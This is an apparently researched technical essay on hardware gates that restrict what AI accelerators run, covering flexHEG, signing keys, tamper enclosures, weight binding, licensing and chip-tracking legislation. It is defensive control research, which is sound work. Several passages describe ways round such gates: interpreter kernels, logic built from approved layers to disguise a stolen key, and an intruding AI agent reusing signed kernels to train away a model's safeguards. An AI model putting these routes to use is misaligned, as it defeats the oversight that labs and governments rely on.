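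According to *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026), the card's software, Sentry, decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against a policy. It also reads the memory of the agent's environment from outside, so the policy can depend on the hash of the software running there. NVIDIA reports that the card can cut off a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. The company is putting BlueField-4 in every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform. It gives a top speed of 800 gigabits per second for enforcing network and file policies.

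Sentry has the structure of a reference monitor, but it checks requests to models, tools and data, not accelerator instructions. When a server's CPU sends a kernel to a GPU in the same server, the kernel doesn't cross the network card. An agent that took over the server could therefore run its own kernels, although Sentry's memory readings might reveal the takeover.

### The flexHEG interlock

The flexHEG proposal is the most detailed design for a gate that has to survive the chip's owner. The 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, suggests that executable instructions pass through a compliance processor before they can load into the main one. Three further layers support that processor:

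- **Inputs** give it context. They include performance counters, authenticated messages from other compliance processors, a tamper-protected clock and, optionally, the chip's location.
- **Tamper detection** disables the chip permanently if someone opens its case.
- **An independent power source** keeps the protection working while the chip is unplugged or in transit. One suggested fail-safe uses power to hold back the self-destruct mechanism, so cutting the power sets it off.

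The memo rates the readiness of these mechanisms between 2 and 6 on a nine-level scale. Its target is at least 7, the level of a prototype demonstrated in real operating conditions.

Petrie and Aarne developed the idea into a hardware design in 2025. Their guarantee processor needs secure storage, a random number generator and hardware for cryptography. Ideally it would also have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, so that it could recompute samples of the GPU's work. The interlock sits on the accelerator's data path and has a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. If all data entering the accelerator must pass through the interlock, the guarantee processor can monitor or block any of it. The guarantee processor can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so one design could work with chips from several makers.

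The interlock also controls which devices can work together:

1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its partners' public keys, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for approval.
3. It generates a session key, encrypts it with each partner's public key, and sends it.
4. Each partner decrypts the session key and loads it into its encryption hardware.

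Devices outside the approved group then receive only ciphertext. Each sender uses one session key for all its partners, because AI jobs often send the same data to many devices. However, a single compromised partner can read that sender's traffic or forge messages from the sender.

Petrie and Aarne favour building the interlock into the network card, mainly because other companies could make one without redesigning the accelerator. But instructions come from the local CPU and bypass the card, as they do in Nvidia's platform. The card could try to read the accelerator's memory directly to check what it is running. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone who controls the server might falsify those reads, and that Nvidia's confidential mode, as of 2025, blocked them. The easiest version to build therefore fails the memo's requirement for instructions, unless the enclosure also contains a trusted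 CPU.

#### Traffic and encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work it would take to encrypt the data on each of an H100's links. They assume that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations, and compare the total with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations that the GPU can perform each second. For a link carrying B bytes a second,

share of compute = 75 × B / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

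| Link | Traffic | Operations per second | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | about 3 TB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11% |
| NVLink, between GPUs | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3% |
| PCIe, towards the host and network | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

The PCIe formula in their report repeats the memory bandwidth, which would give 11%. Using the PCIe bandwidth of 128 GB/s instead gives 0.48%, so their stated result of 0.5% is correct.

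These figures are only a rough guide to scale, because the GPU's headline speed counts multiplications and additions in its matrix units, which are not built for the table lookups in AES encryption. A real design would use dedicated encryption engines, which are already common in network cards. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Rubin platform encrypts data across a whole rack, and advises buyers to verify attestation before they deploy it.

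If the interlock can't encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a random sample of blocks. The sender attaches a tag to every block, but only some tags are real, and an attacker can't tell which. Checking one block in N cuts the work by a factor of N. Sampling is poorly suited to an instruction gate, because an attacker may need to alter only one command.

Checking instructions involves much less data than encrypting everything. The 5 MB/s of kernel descriptions estimated earlier for one busy chip is about 0.004% of the PCIe traffic. But instructions are hard to find in that traffic, because a kernel's code reaches the accelerator as an ordinary copy into its memory.

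### A working device on the PCIe link

The academic prototype in *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is unconnected with flexHEG, but it is closer to the memo's interlock than a network card is. It is a controller that sits between a server and its accelerator and mediates all access to the accelerator. The team built it on a reconfigurable chip and tested it with five accelerators from three companies, one of them an NPU from Tenstorrent. The controller slowed language models by 0.05% to 5.67%.

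PCIe carries data and commands in packets, each with a header that gives its type, sender and address. The controller compares the headers with two tables. The first rejects every packet that doesn't come from an authorised virtual machine. The second chooses what to do with the rest:

- It decrypts sensitive data and code and checks their integrity.
- It checks less sensitive writes for tampering without decrypting them, and verifies important settings such as the page-table register.
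- It passes routine packets, such as interrupts, straight through.

When a job ends, the controller can reset the accelerator to clear its memory, caches and registers.

ccAI aims to protect a cloud customer's data from the cloud's operator, so it doesn't verify programs. It accepts any kernel from an authorised virtual machine, and it trusts the accelerator's firmware. Still, it would be a good starting point for a gate. Its controller handles protected code in decrypted form on the way to the accelerator, so it could hash or analyse the exact bytes. The controller would then have to hold back the start command until the check had passed, and block later writes to the memory that contains the code. It still wouldn't check work that the accelerator launches for itself.

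### Prototypes and timescales

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Some funding followed from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists grants expected to total $4.1 million. The largest recipients were Earendil, with $1.34 million for two projects, and the engineering company Amodo Design, with $1.23 million. Three university projects were to share about $1 million, and TamperSec, which makes enclosures, was to receive $461,000.

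No public prototype seems to combine an instruction interlock with a tamper-responsive enclosure, but published results cover parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use, and a project supported by the same fund has tested ways to destroy a GPU when someone tampers with it.

If the design had to go into new chips, it would still take years to have an effect after it was finished. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the manufacturer started work in December 2026, it would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

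The second part of the estimate depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Petrie and Aarne cite growth of about 2.3 times a year in Nvidia's installed computing power. If that continued and every new chip had a gate, older chips would provide

1 / 2.3^2.7 ≈ 11%

of the total after 2.7 years and about 4% after 3.9. Slower growth would lengthen the wait. Retrofitting could take 2 to 4 years if integration turned out to be easy, which is one reason they prefer the network card in spite of its limits.

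### Secure boot and device keys

A gate that runs as firmware depends on the process that loads it. Otherwise an attacker could replace it with a version that approves everything. Secure boot prevents this in four steps:

1. At power-on, the processor runs a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip.
2. This program reads the firmware and a public key, and compares the key's hash with one stored in the chip's fuses.
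3. It verifies the signature on the firmware, and checks that its version number is not below a minimum in protected memory.
4. If everything matches, it starts the firmware, which checks the next piece of software in the same way.

The version check protects against rollback in the same way as it does for signed kernels. It matters more here because an old gate with a known flaw could admit any kernel. To fail closed, the chip must also keep the compute units off until the last step has succeeded.

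Nobody can replace the permanent program, so a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip. In 2018 researchers found such a mistake in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. It let anyone with physical access run unsigned code, and no update could repair the consoles already sold. Even if the program has no mistakes, an attacker with physical access may be able to make the chip skip a check by disturbing its operation, so designers repeat critical checks and compare the results.

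Each gate also needs its own private key to prove its identity and sign statements about its firmware. In Wang and colleagues' controller, the vendor installs a permanent key at the factory, and the controller generates another each time it starts, for signing reports. A remote user sends a nonce, and the controller returns it in a signed report with the hashes of the firmware it loaded. If the hashes look wrong, the user can refuse to send any data.

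That refusal works when the user has something the machine's operator wants. An owner who runs their own job on their own data can ignore a bad report, so attestation alone does not restrain them.

### Who holds the signing keys

On current accelerators, the manufacturer usually holds the key that signs firmware. If the gate is firmware on Nvidia's chip and the chip accepts anything Nvidia has signed, Nvidia can sign a version without the gate, even if many parties are supposed to approve each change. To prevent this, the permanent boot program would have to require the other parties' signatures too.

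General Dynamics Mission Systems lets customers keep the keys that protect what their processors load. That suits an army guarding its own equipment, but if the gate is meant to restrict the chip's owner, the owner can't hold the signing key.

The damage from a theft depends on which key the thief gets:

| Stolen key | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's firmware key | Sign a gate that approves everything, for every device that trusts the key |
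| One of several update keys | Nothing alone, but an attacker then needs one fewer accomplice |
| One device's private key | Impersonate that device and sign false reports |
| One accelerator's session key | Read or forge that accelerator's traffic until the key changes |

The manufacturer's key is by far the most valuable, and such keys have been stolen. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ took two code-signing certificates from Nvidia, and other criminals used them to sign malware for Windows. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. These certificates were not the ones used to sign GPU firmware. A thief with a firmware key would still need to install the false firmware, which is easy for a chip's owner and harder for an outsider.

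A key extracted from even one device can do wide damage if verifiers don't notice that many machines are using it. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and used them to pass the attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing while the GPU work ran outside the protected environment. A gate should therefore keep its private key in the same hardware that makes the admission decisions, and not rely on the host's CPU for attestation.

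#### Approval by several parties

In the flexHEG design, a firmware update needs valid signatures from multiple parties, at least k out of a group of n that could include governments, a manufacturer and an international body. The guarantee processor hashes the new firmware, verifies each signature against its list of authorised signers, ignores duplicates, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

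Suppose five parties each have a 5% chance of losing their key to the same attacker, independently of one another. With a single signer, the chance of a forged update is 5%. If three of the five must sign, it is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

Requiring four signatures reduces it to about 0.003%. But n − k + 1 parties can block any update by refusing to sign, so under this rule two could stop an urgent repair. The calculation also understates the risk by treating key thefts as independent, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one brand of key storage may be able to steal keys from several parties at once.

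Petrie and Aarne publish pseudocode for this check. It counts signatures but ignores the version number, so on its own it would accept an old version that the parties had properly approved. It therefore also needs rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne list as a separate requirement for the processor.

They also propose different thresholds for different changes. Adjusting a number within a fixed range might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might need a supermajority. An update can also change the list of signers or k. The rule for approving such updates is therefore the most sensitive part of the design, since a coalition that gathers enough signatures once could remove all the other signers.

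An owner may not want to install an update that tightens the rules. The chip could enforce updates by stopping unless it regularly receives a licence that specifies a minimum version. With a three-month licence, the owner could delay an update for up to three months. Owners also have reason to be cautious, because the signers could one day agree to cripple the chips. A permanent set of minimum rules that no update can tighten would limit that risk, but nobody could then fix a flaw in those rules without the owner's cooperation.

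### Enclosures

None of these keys protects a gate from an owner who can cut it out of the circuit. A **tamper-evident** enclosure makes such interference visible to an inspector. Seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material would be relatively quick to adapt, and Petrie and Aarne think a first version could be ready in one to three years.

Inspectors can check a random sample of devices instead of every one. If someone has altered 1% of the chips in a large data centre, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To detect the tampering, the inspectors must also be able to recognise it, and the owner must let them in. Petrie and Aarne note that some older seals can apparently be defeated.

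A **tamper-responsive** enclosure responds automatically when its sensor readings change. The sensors run on a battery and measure either the electrical properties of a fine conductive mesh in the walls or the way radio waves reflect inside. Erasing the keys is enough if the aim is to keep data secret, but stopping the owner from using the chip without its gate requires disabling the chip permanently.

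Another option is to derive the key from the enclosure. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny variations in a material into a number that is hard to copy. If the mesh serves as the PUF, damaging it destroys the key, with no need for a battery. But reading the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Destroying the key also disables the chip only if the chip needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware. A leaked copy of that firmware would unlock every chip that uses it.

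Permanent destruction is hard to achieve reliably. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk, describes eight tests of physically destroying a processor. Some set-ups pulverised the chip, but in three tests it survived or the outcome was unclear. The method also raises safety problems and would need permits for storage and transport.

False alarms would also destroy accelerators. If each accelerator had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 100 annually. A saboteur could set off the alarms on purpose.

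#### Heat and repairs

Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, mostly for small cryptographic processors that produce little heat. An Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure passes between the chip and its cooler, all of that heat has to flow through it. The temperature difference across a layer is

ΔT = P × d / (λ × A),

where P is the power, d the thickness, λ the material's thermal conductivity and A the area. Take a layer of plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, over about 1,600 square millimetres of chip. The formula gives 375 °C, which would destroy the chip. The same thickness of copper would add about 0.2 °C, but a solid sheet of copper is not a tamper sensor.

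The alternative is to enclose the cooler too. Air cooling then needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metal foam so that no straight path leads inside. Liquid cooling is easier to combine with a sealed box, because the coolant can circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Repairs are the other problem, because if nobody may open the enclosure, a single failed part can mean losing the accelerator. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 GPUs and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Sealing a whole rack with a few spare GPUs inside would tolerate some failures and fit existing equipment better, but an attacker who opened one enclosure would gain access to dozens of GPUs.

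#### Attackers with a state's resources

The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates the physical protection of cryptographic devices. In April 2025, only four devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines, had its highest rating. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. TamperSec is trying to bring comparable protection to AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h writes that the company's product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to chips, but this is the company's own description, not a test result.

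Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They can't say how much this would cost per device, which matters when an attacker needs many chips. Suppose developing an attack costs F and applying it to each chip costs c. Stealing one model's weights may take a single chip and so cost F + c. Defeating the gates on 100,000 chips costs F + 100,000c, and at $10,000 a chip the second term is $1 billion. An enclosure that a state can open may therefore still deter it from opening 100,000. The exception is a flaw that the attacker can exploit through software, which makes c almost zero.

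### The supply chain

An attacker can also interfere before the enclosure is sealed. A state might influence the design to give the gate a weakness that only the state knows about, or alter the chip during manufacture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concludes that no single technique for checking a chip's design or fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The survey's examples include malicious circuit designs bought from suppliers, changes to the silicon too subtle for ordinary inspection, and substitution of an entire die. No update can repair this kind of tampering after the chip has shipped.

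Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Each device could also use three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result, so that one compromised processor could not open the gate by itself. However, using more suppliers also creates more opportunities for sabotage.

Retrofitted gates have a simpler weakness, because someone can divert accelerators before the gate is installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related attack in which an owner builds a cluster from both compliant chips and chips that lack the required protections. Encrypted links between approved devices help against such mixed clusters, because a chip without a gate cannot obtain the session keys, but a cluster made entirely of ungated chips doesn't need those keys.

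Cankaya and colleagues propose a device at the edge of the data centre, which avoids the need to trust any single processor. It would hash all traffic to and from the outside world, and passive optical splitters would let the owner and the inspector each observe what the other's equipment sends. The researchers have not built it, but expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. The device could expose hidden work later, when the owner has to account for the recorded traffic, but it would not stop a forbidden kernel from running inside the data centre.

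### Verifying the gate's own code

A flaw in the gate's software could undo all the physical protection at once, so this code deserves a formal proof. For a job j, the central property is

release(j, t) ⟹ there is an earlier time s at which j passed the check, and j did not change between s and t.

The proof should also rule out memory errors in the code that reads submitted jobs, since a hostile host can choose every byte of a job. It should also show that a crash or timeout leaves the job blocked.

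Proofs of this kind have worked on real systems. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the proposal, Dalrymple (2025) cites HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran to build software without exploitable bugs. In one trial, an unmanned helicopter used seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. An attack team that already controlled part of the helicopter's computer tried for six weeks to take over the rest and failed.

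There is little public evidence about formal verification on Nvidia's GPUs. Petrie and Aarne write only that the security logic on the GPU's internal processors "appears to be formally verified". Nvidia has adopted SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove properties of code, for some of its security firmware. SPARK proofs vary in what they establish, and a basic one shows that a program has no run-time errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Proving that the firmware never releases an unapproved job would first require a precise definition of "unapproved". Nvidia's firmware has no such definition because its purpose is not to judge customers' kernels.

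A proof about the firmware would not cover the design around it, and El-Hadedy's proof has the same limit. Even if the firmware were fully verified, the bookkeeping that Gu and colleagues found exposed to the host on the H100 could still be exposed.

The work required used to be a strong objection. Proving seL4's roughly 9,000 lines of code correct originally took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. AI has since greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, as the 65,000 lines behind the Keel checker suggest. People still have to decide what the gate should guarantee and confirm that the formal property expresses it.

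## What a working gate would guarantee, and what it would not

Suppose that somebody builds a gate with no route around it, no way to tamper with it and a correct proof of its code. Let A be the set of everything the policy admits, and E the set of everything the compute units ever execute. The gate guarantees that

E ⊆ A,

which means that every executed instruction sequence belongs to the admitted set. If every member of A has some property, then everything the chip runs has that property too. But if even one member of A can do a certain kind of harm, the harm remains possible, because that member may be the one that runs. The guarantee also doesn't promise that anything will run. A gate that refuses every program satisfies it perfectly.

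The practical guarantee depends on the check that defines A. If the check is a signature, the key's owner approved every program on the chip, unless somebody stole the key. On Apple's engine, the signer is an automatic service, so a signature shows only that Apple's compiler produced the program.

A memory-safety check prevents any job from reading or overwriting another job's memory, no matter who wrote the job. A job that passes may still return wrong results, pass information through its timing, or send out anything in its own buffers. Memory safety also holds when jobs are combined. If two jobs each stay inside their own buffers, running one after the other is also safe.

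Rules about order are harder to combine across jobs. Suppose an automaton starts every job in the state "clean". It will admit a job consisting of LOAD_SECRET and COMPUTE, and then a second job consisting only of EXPORT, and the two together leak the secret. To guarantee that the chip never exports a secret unencrypted, the automaton has to keep its state between jobs, and A has to be a set of complete device histories.

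### The same kernels with different weights

None of these properties concerns what a model is for. A network's weights are data, and a kernel handles them like any other array. Take the last layer of a toy model that either refuses a request or complies with it. The layer receives two numbers, 1 and 2, and multiplies them by two rows of weights:

refuse: 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 3

comply: 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2

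The larger score determines the output, so the model refuses. If someone swaps the two rows, the scores become 2 and 3, and the model complies with everything it used to refuse. In both cases the chip performs four multiplications and two additions, at the same addresses and in the same order.

In a conventional network of any size, the instructions depend on the architecture and the shape of the input but not on the values. Write I(W, x) for the instruction sequence that the chip executes with weights W and input x. For any two sets of weights,

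I(W₁, x) = I(W₂, x),

so a gate that decides from the instructions alone must give both models the same answer. This is a harder limit than Rice's theorem. Cleverer analysis can prove more programs safe, but no analysis can recover information that the instructions don't contain.

Designers often want the instructions to stay the same regardless of the input. GuardNN relies on this uniformity to argue that timing and memory accesses reveal nothing about a user's data. A gate that checks only instructions has as little information about that data as an eavesdropper observing timing and memory accesses. Mixture-of-experts models do vary their instructions from token to token, but the choice of experts is a poor indicator of whether a model will help someone write malware.

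### Kernels that interpret their input

Data can also act as a program. Suppose the approver signs a kernel that repeatedly reads a few numbers from an input array. The kernel adds two values if the first number is 0, multiplies them if it is 1, copies a value somewhere else if it is 2, and jumps to another place in the array if it is 3. This kernel is an interpreter. Its bytes never change, so its hash always matches, but whoever writes the array decides what the chip does.

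A signature on an interpreter guarantees very little, because the program that matters is in the unsigned array the interpreter reads. A proof of memory safety guarantees much more, because it covers every possible input. If the kernel tests each address before using it, no array can make it access memory outside its buffers. A check on order still works if it covers the individual copies, but not if it covers only kernel launches, because one launch can now contain any number of steps in any order.

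AMD's NPU already has something like an interpreter, because its signed firmware executes whatever control code the application supplies. Developers also have reason to write interpreters for speed. In 2025, researchers at Stanford merged a small Llama model into a single GPU kernel that reads a list of tasks from memory and carries them out.

An approver could reject every kernel whose branches or addresses depend on its input. That would exclude the kernel described above, but ordinary network layers can compute logic without any branches. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

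1 − max(0, a + b − 1)

equals 0 when both are 1, and equals 1 otherwise. This is a NAND gate, from which an engineer can build any digital circuit. Neural networks consist largely of weighted sums and functions like max(0, ·), so someone who chooses the weights can make approved layers run any circuit that fits. It would be absurdly slow, since adding two 64-bit numbers takes several hundred such gates. Nobody would steal computing power this way, but a small task, such as disguising a stolen key before sending it out, looks feasible.

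### Admitting the weights as well

One remedy is to admit code, weights and configuration together instead of the code alone. The gate hashes all three and runs the job only if the approver has listed that combination.

Several designs from 2026 measure models in this way for attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a signed measurement of the inference software, the weights, the prompt template and the security settings, which an outside verifier compares with a public list of approved hashes. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a server running open-source code hashes the proprietary weights it loads, and an auditor's certificate links that hash to test results, such as a score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in text. Both systems only produce evidence, whereas a gate would block a job that failed the check.

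Binding the weights solves the problem of the swapped rows, because the altered model has a different hash. An evaluator can test a model and know that the chip will run exactly that model. The tuple can also include a filter that screens users' requests, and the gate then guarantees that nobody has removed the filter. The gate doesn't guarantee that the filter or the tests are any good. *Position* (2026) makes the same point about signed AI documentation.

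Hashing is practical for a model that doesn't change. At the 2 GB per second assumed earlier, 70 GB of weights take 35 seconds to hash. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the system hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every answer. That is safe only if nobody can change the weights afterwards. The weights are too large for a private on-chip copy, so the gate would have to lock the memory or verify each block as it arrives.

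Deciding which arrays count as weights is harder. The attention step in a language model multiplies two arrays that both come from the input, so the approved kernels include one that multiplies any two arrays. A hostile host could give that kernel unapproved weights and label them as input. The host could also load adapters this way, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model's own. To prevent this, the approver has to fix where every operand comes from, which means approving the whole computation as one program or one declared graph.

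#### Fine-tuning and prompts

Every training step produces new weights that nobody has approved, so a fixed list of approved weights would rule out training. The approver could instead sign the starting weights, the training code and the data. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes something similar for distributed models, with each fine-tuned version cryptographically linked to its predecessor. The link shows which model a version came from, but even if that model behaved well, this is weak evidence that the new version will. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples.

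Prompts are a bigger gap, because they change a model's behaviour while the code, weights and configuration stay the same. The configuration can include an operator's standing instructions, but there are too many possible user requests to include those as well. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token requests. An approved model might also behave differently after reading a web page, or several hours into a task, and the evaluator can test only a tiny sample of such contexts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a signed statement that ties each output to the model, the input and the system prompt. This would help an investigator later but would not prevent a harmful answer.

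#### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released a standard for controlling where a model's weights can run. It is for builders who let customers run a model on their own infrastructure. As Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the Weight Custody Manifest keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's machine meets conditions that the builder has signed:

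1. The workload asks a key broker for a single-use challenge.
2. The CPU, and the GPU if the builder requires it, sign evidence that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a key for the reply.
3. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, the revocation status and the age of the evidence.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this workload can open it.

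The reference code passes all 91 checks in the public test suite, but the suite uses synthetic evidence based on made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The demonstration runs the broker and the workload in a single Python process with a placeholder key. These tests show that the protocol's logic behaves as written, but they don't test any chip. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, which would be better evidence if outsiders could repeat it. Even on real hardware, a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key.

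The manifest also doesn't make the accelerator refuse unapproved weights, which a gate would need to do to restrict the chip's owner. It keeps approved weights off unapproved machines, but somebody with their own weights never needs a key from the broker.

### An intruder with administrator rights

Suppose an AI agent or a human attacker has taken over a server in a laboratory's training cluster. The gate checks signatures, and the laboratory has signed its own training kernels.

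The intruder first compiles a new kernel, which the gate refuses. It then tries an old signed kernel with a known flaw, which the gate also refuses because the kernel's version is too low. These refusals deny the intruder the low-level tricks that a custom binary makes possible. But when the intruder submits the laboratory's own training kernels with different data, the gate admits them all.

The intruder could do a lot with those kernels. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its 16-bit peak. With 1,000 of them for eight hours overnight, the intruder gets

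1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 28,800 ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on roughly 27 billion tokens, far more than needed to remove a model's safeguards.

Stopping this requires checking something other than the code. A limit on how much can be run would cap the damage, although the intruder could use up the laboratory's own allowance. A check on purpose would compare the job with what the laboratory declared it would run. Hardware can't judge the purpose itself, so somebody has to examine the declared data and starting weights before approving them. The strongest option is a licence for one particular job, signed on a machine that the intruder doesn't control. A laboratory could do this with a second computer and a cautious engineer. Governments would need the same checks to work on chips that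 other people possess.

### Offline licensing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. One mechanism it discusses is offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it has a cryptographic licence to do so. The paper presents this as a future option, in case the risks come to justify it or for use with less trusted owners.

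The chip can check the licence by itself, so it needs no network connection, and the owner could bring the licence on a memory stick. Each licence would work only once and on one chip. It might also contain a quota of operations, which the chip adds to a protected counter. Each operation reduces the counter, and the compute units stop when it reaches zero.

A quota of 10²¹ operations would allow one H100 to train for about 29 days at the rate above, so a regulator could use quotas of that size to review each owner monthly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that modified firmware could make some existing accelerators require periodic authorisation, renewed only if auditors have received evidence of permitted use. This would be quicker than designing new chips, but it would rely on the accelerators' existing physical security, which is limited.

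Licences restrict how much each chip does, but not what the chips do together. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which equals 100,000 of these monthly quotas. A developer could use that many quotas to train one large model or to run 100,000 separate small jobs, and no single chip's counter would show the difference.

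### Counting operations across chips

A rule about the size of a training run needs a total that follows the model from chip to chip. In Petrie and Aarne's design, running totals travel with the data. Many results depend on the same earlier work, so the totals must be calculated in a way that avoids counting that work more than once.

Suppose chip 1 uses 100 operations to produce an array. Chips 2 and 3 each take a copy and perform 10 more operations on it. Chip 4 then combines their results with one operation. The true total is 121. If chip 4 adds its own operation to the totals attached to its two inputs, it gets 110 + 110 + 1 = 221, because chip 1's 100 operations are counted twice.

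The error would be much larger in a real network. Modern models contain residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so both terms of each sum include all the earlier work. The total would double at every layer, and after 60 layers the first operation would be counted 2⁶⁰ times, or about 10¹⁸. Taking the larger of the two totals avoids this doubling but gives 111 in the example, which leaves out chip 3's work.

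One rule that gives the right answer is to keep a separate subtotal for each chip. When two arrays meet, the gate takes the larger subtotal for each chip and adds up only at the end:

| Array | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Chip 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of chip 2 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| Output of chip 3 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 110 |
| Combined result | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 121 |

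This works if each subtotal counts only one job and never decreases. With 100,000 chips and eight bytes per entry, the table takes 800 KB, which is too much to attach to every small message. The chips could exchange it once per training step instead.

The total also has to carry over when the owner saves and reloads the weights. Otherwise an owner could divide a large run into ten small ones and start from zero each time. The saved file needs an authenticated count, and weights that arrive without one need some assumed starting value. Distillation, where a developer trains a new model on text that an older model generated, is a harder loophole to close. The text carries no count, so the new model's total leaves out the work that went into the older one.

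### Legislation and products in December 2026

No US law requires accelerators to check what they run. The closest measure is the Chip Security Act, a bill about where chips are located. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to stop chips being smuggled to China. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* that it had approved the bill. *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, gives the vote as 42 to 0.

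The committee's version of the bill applies to exported advanced chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the central clause, which gives the government up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone somewhere illegal. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and "periodic" inspections are one option. Rehman, who has no legal training, fairly objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

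The toughest option is for the chip to answer a signal, or ping, from a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than

300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further off, but can't make it seem closer without moving its key. The industry has given mixed signals about whether this is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Bill Foster, one of the bill's cosponsors. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could do it, though never in writing.

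Cost to the government is not much of an obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates $12 million of federal spending through 2031, if Congress provides the money. The estimate doesn't include what the chipmakers would spend.

By December the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act alongside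 two other measures that also tighten export controls. A chip needs its own protected key to answer pings, and a gate needs one too. The law could therefore lead manufacturers to build that part of a gate, but it wouldn't make them build the rest.

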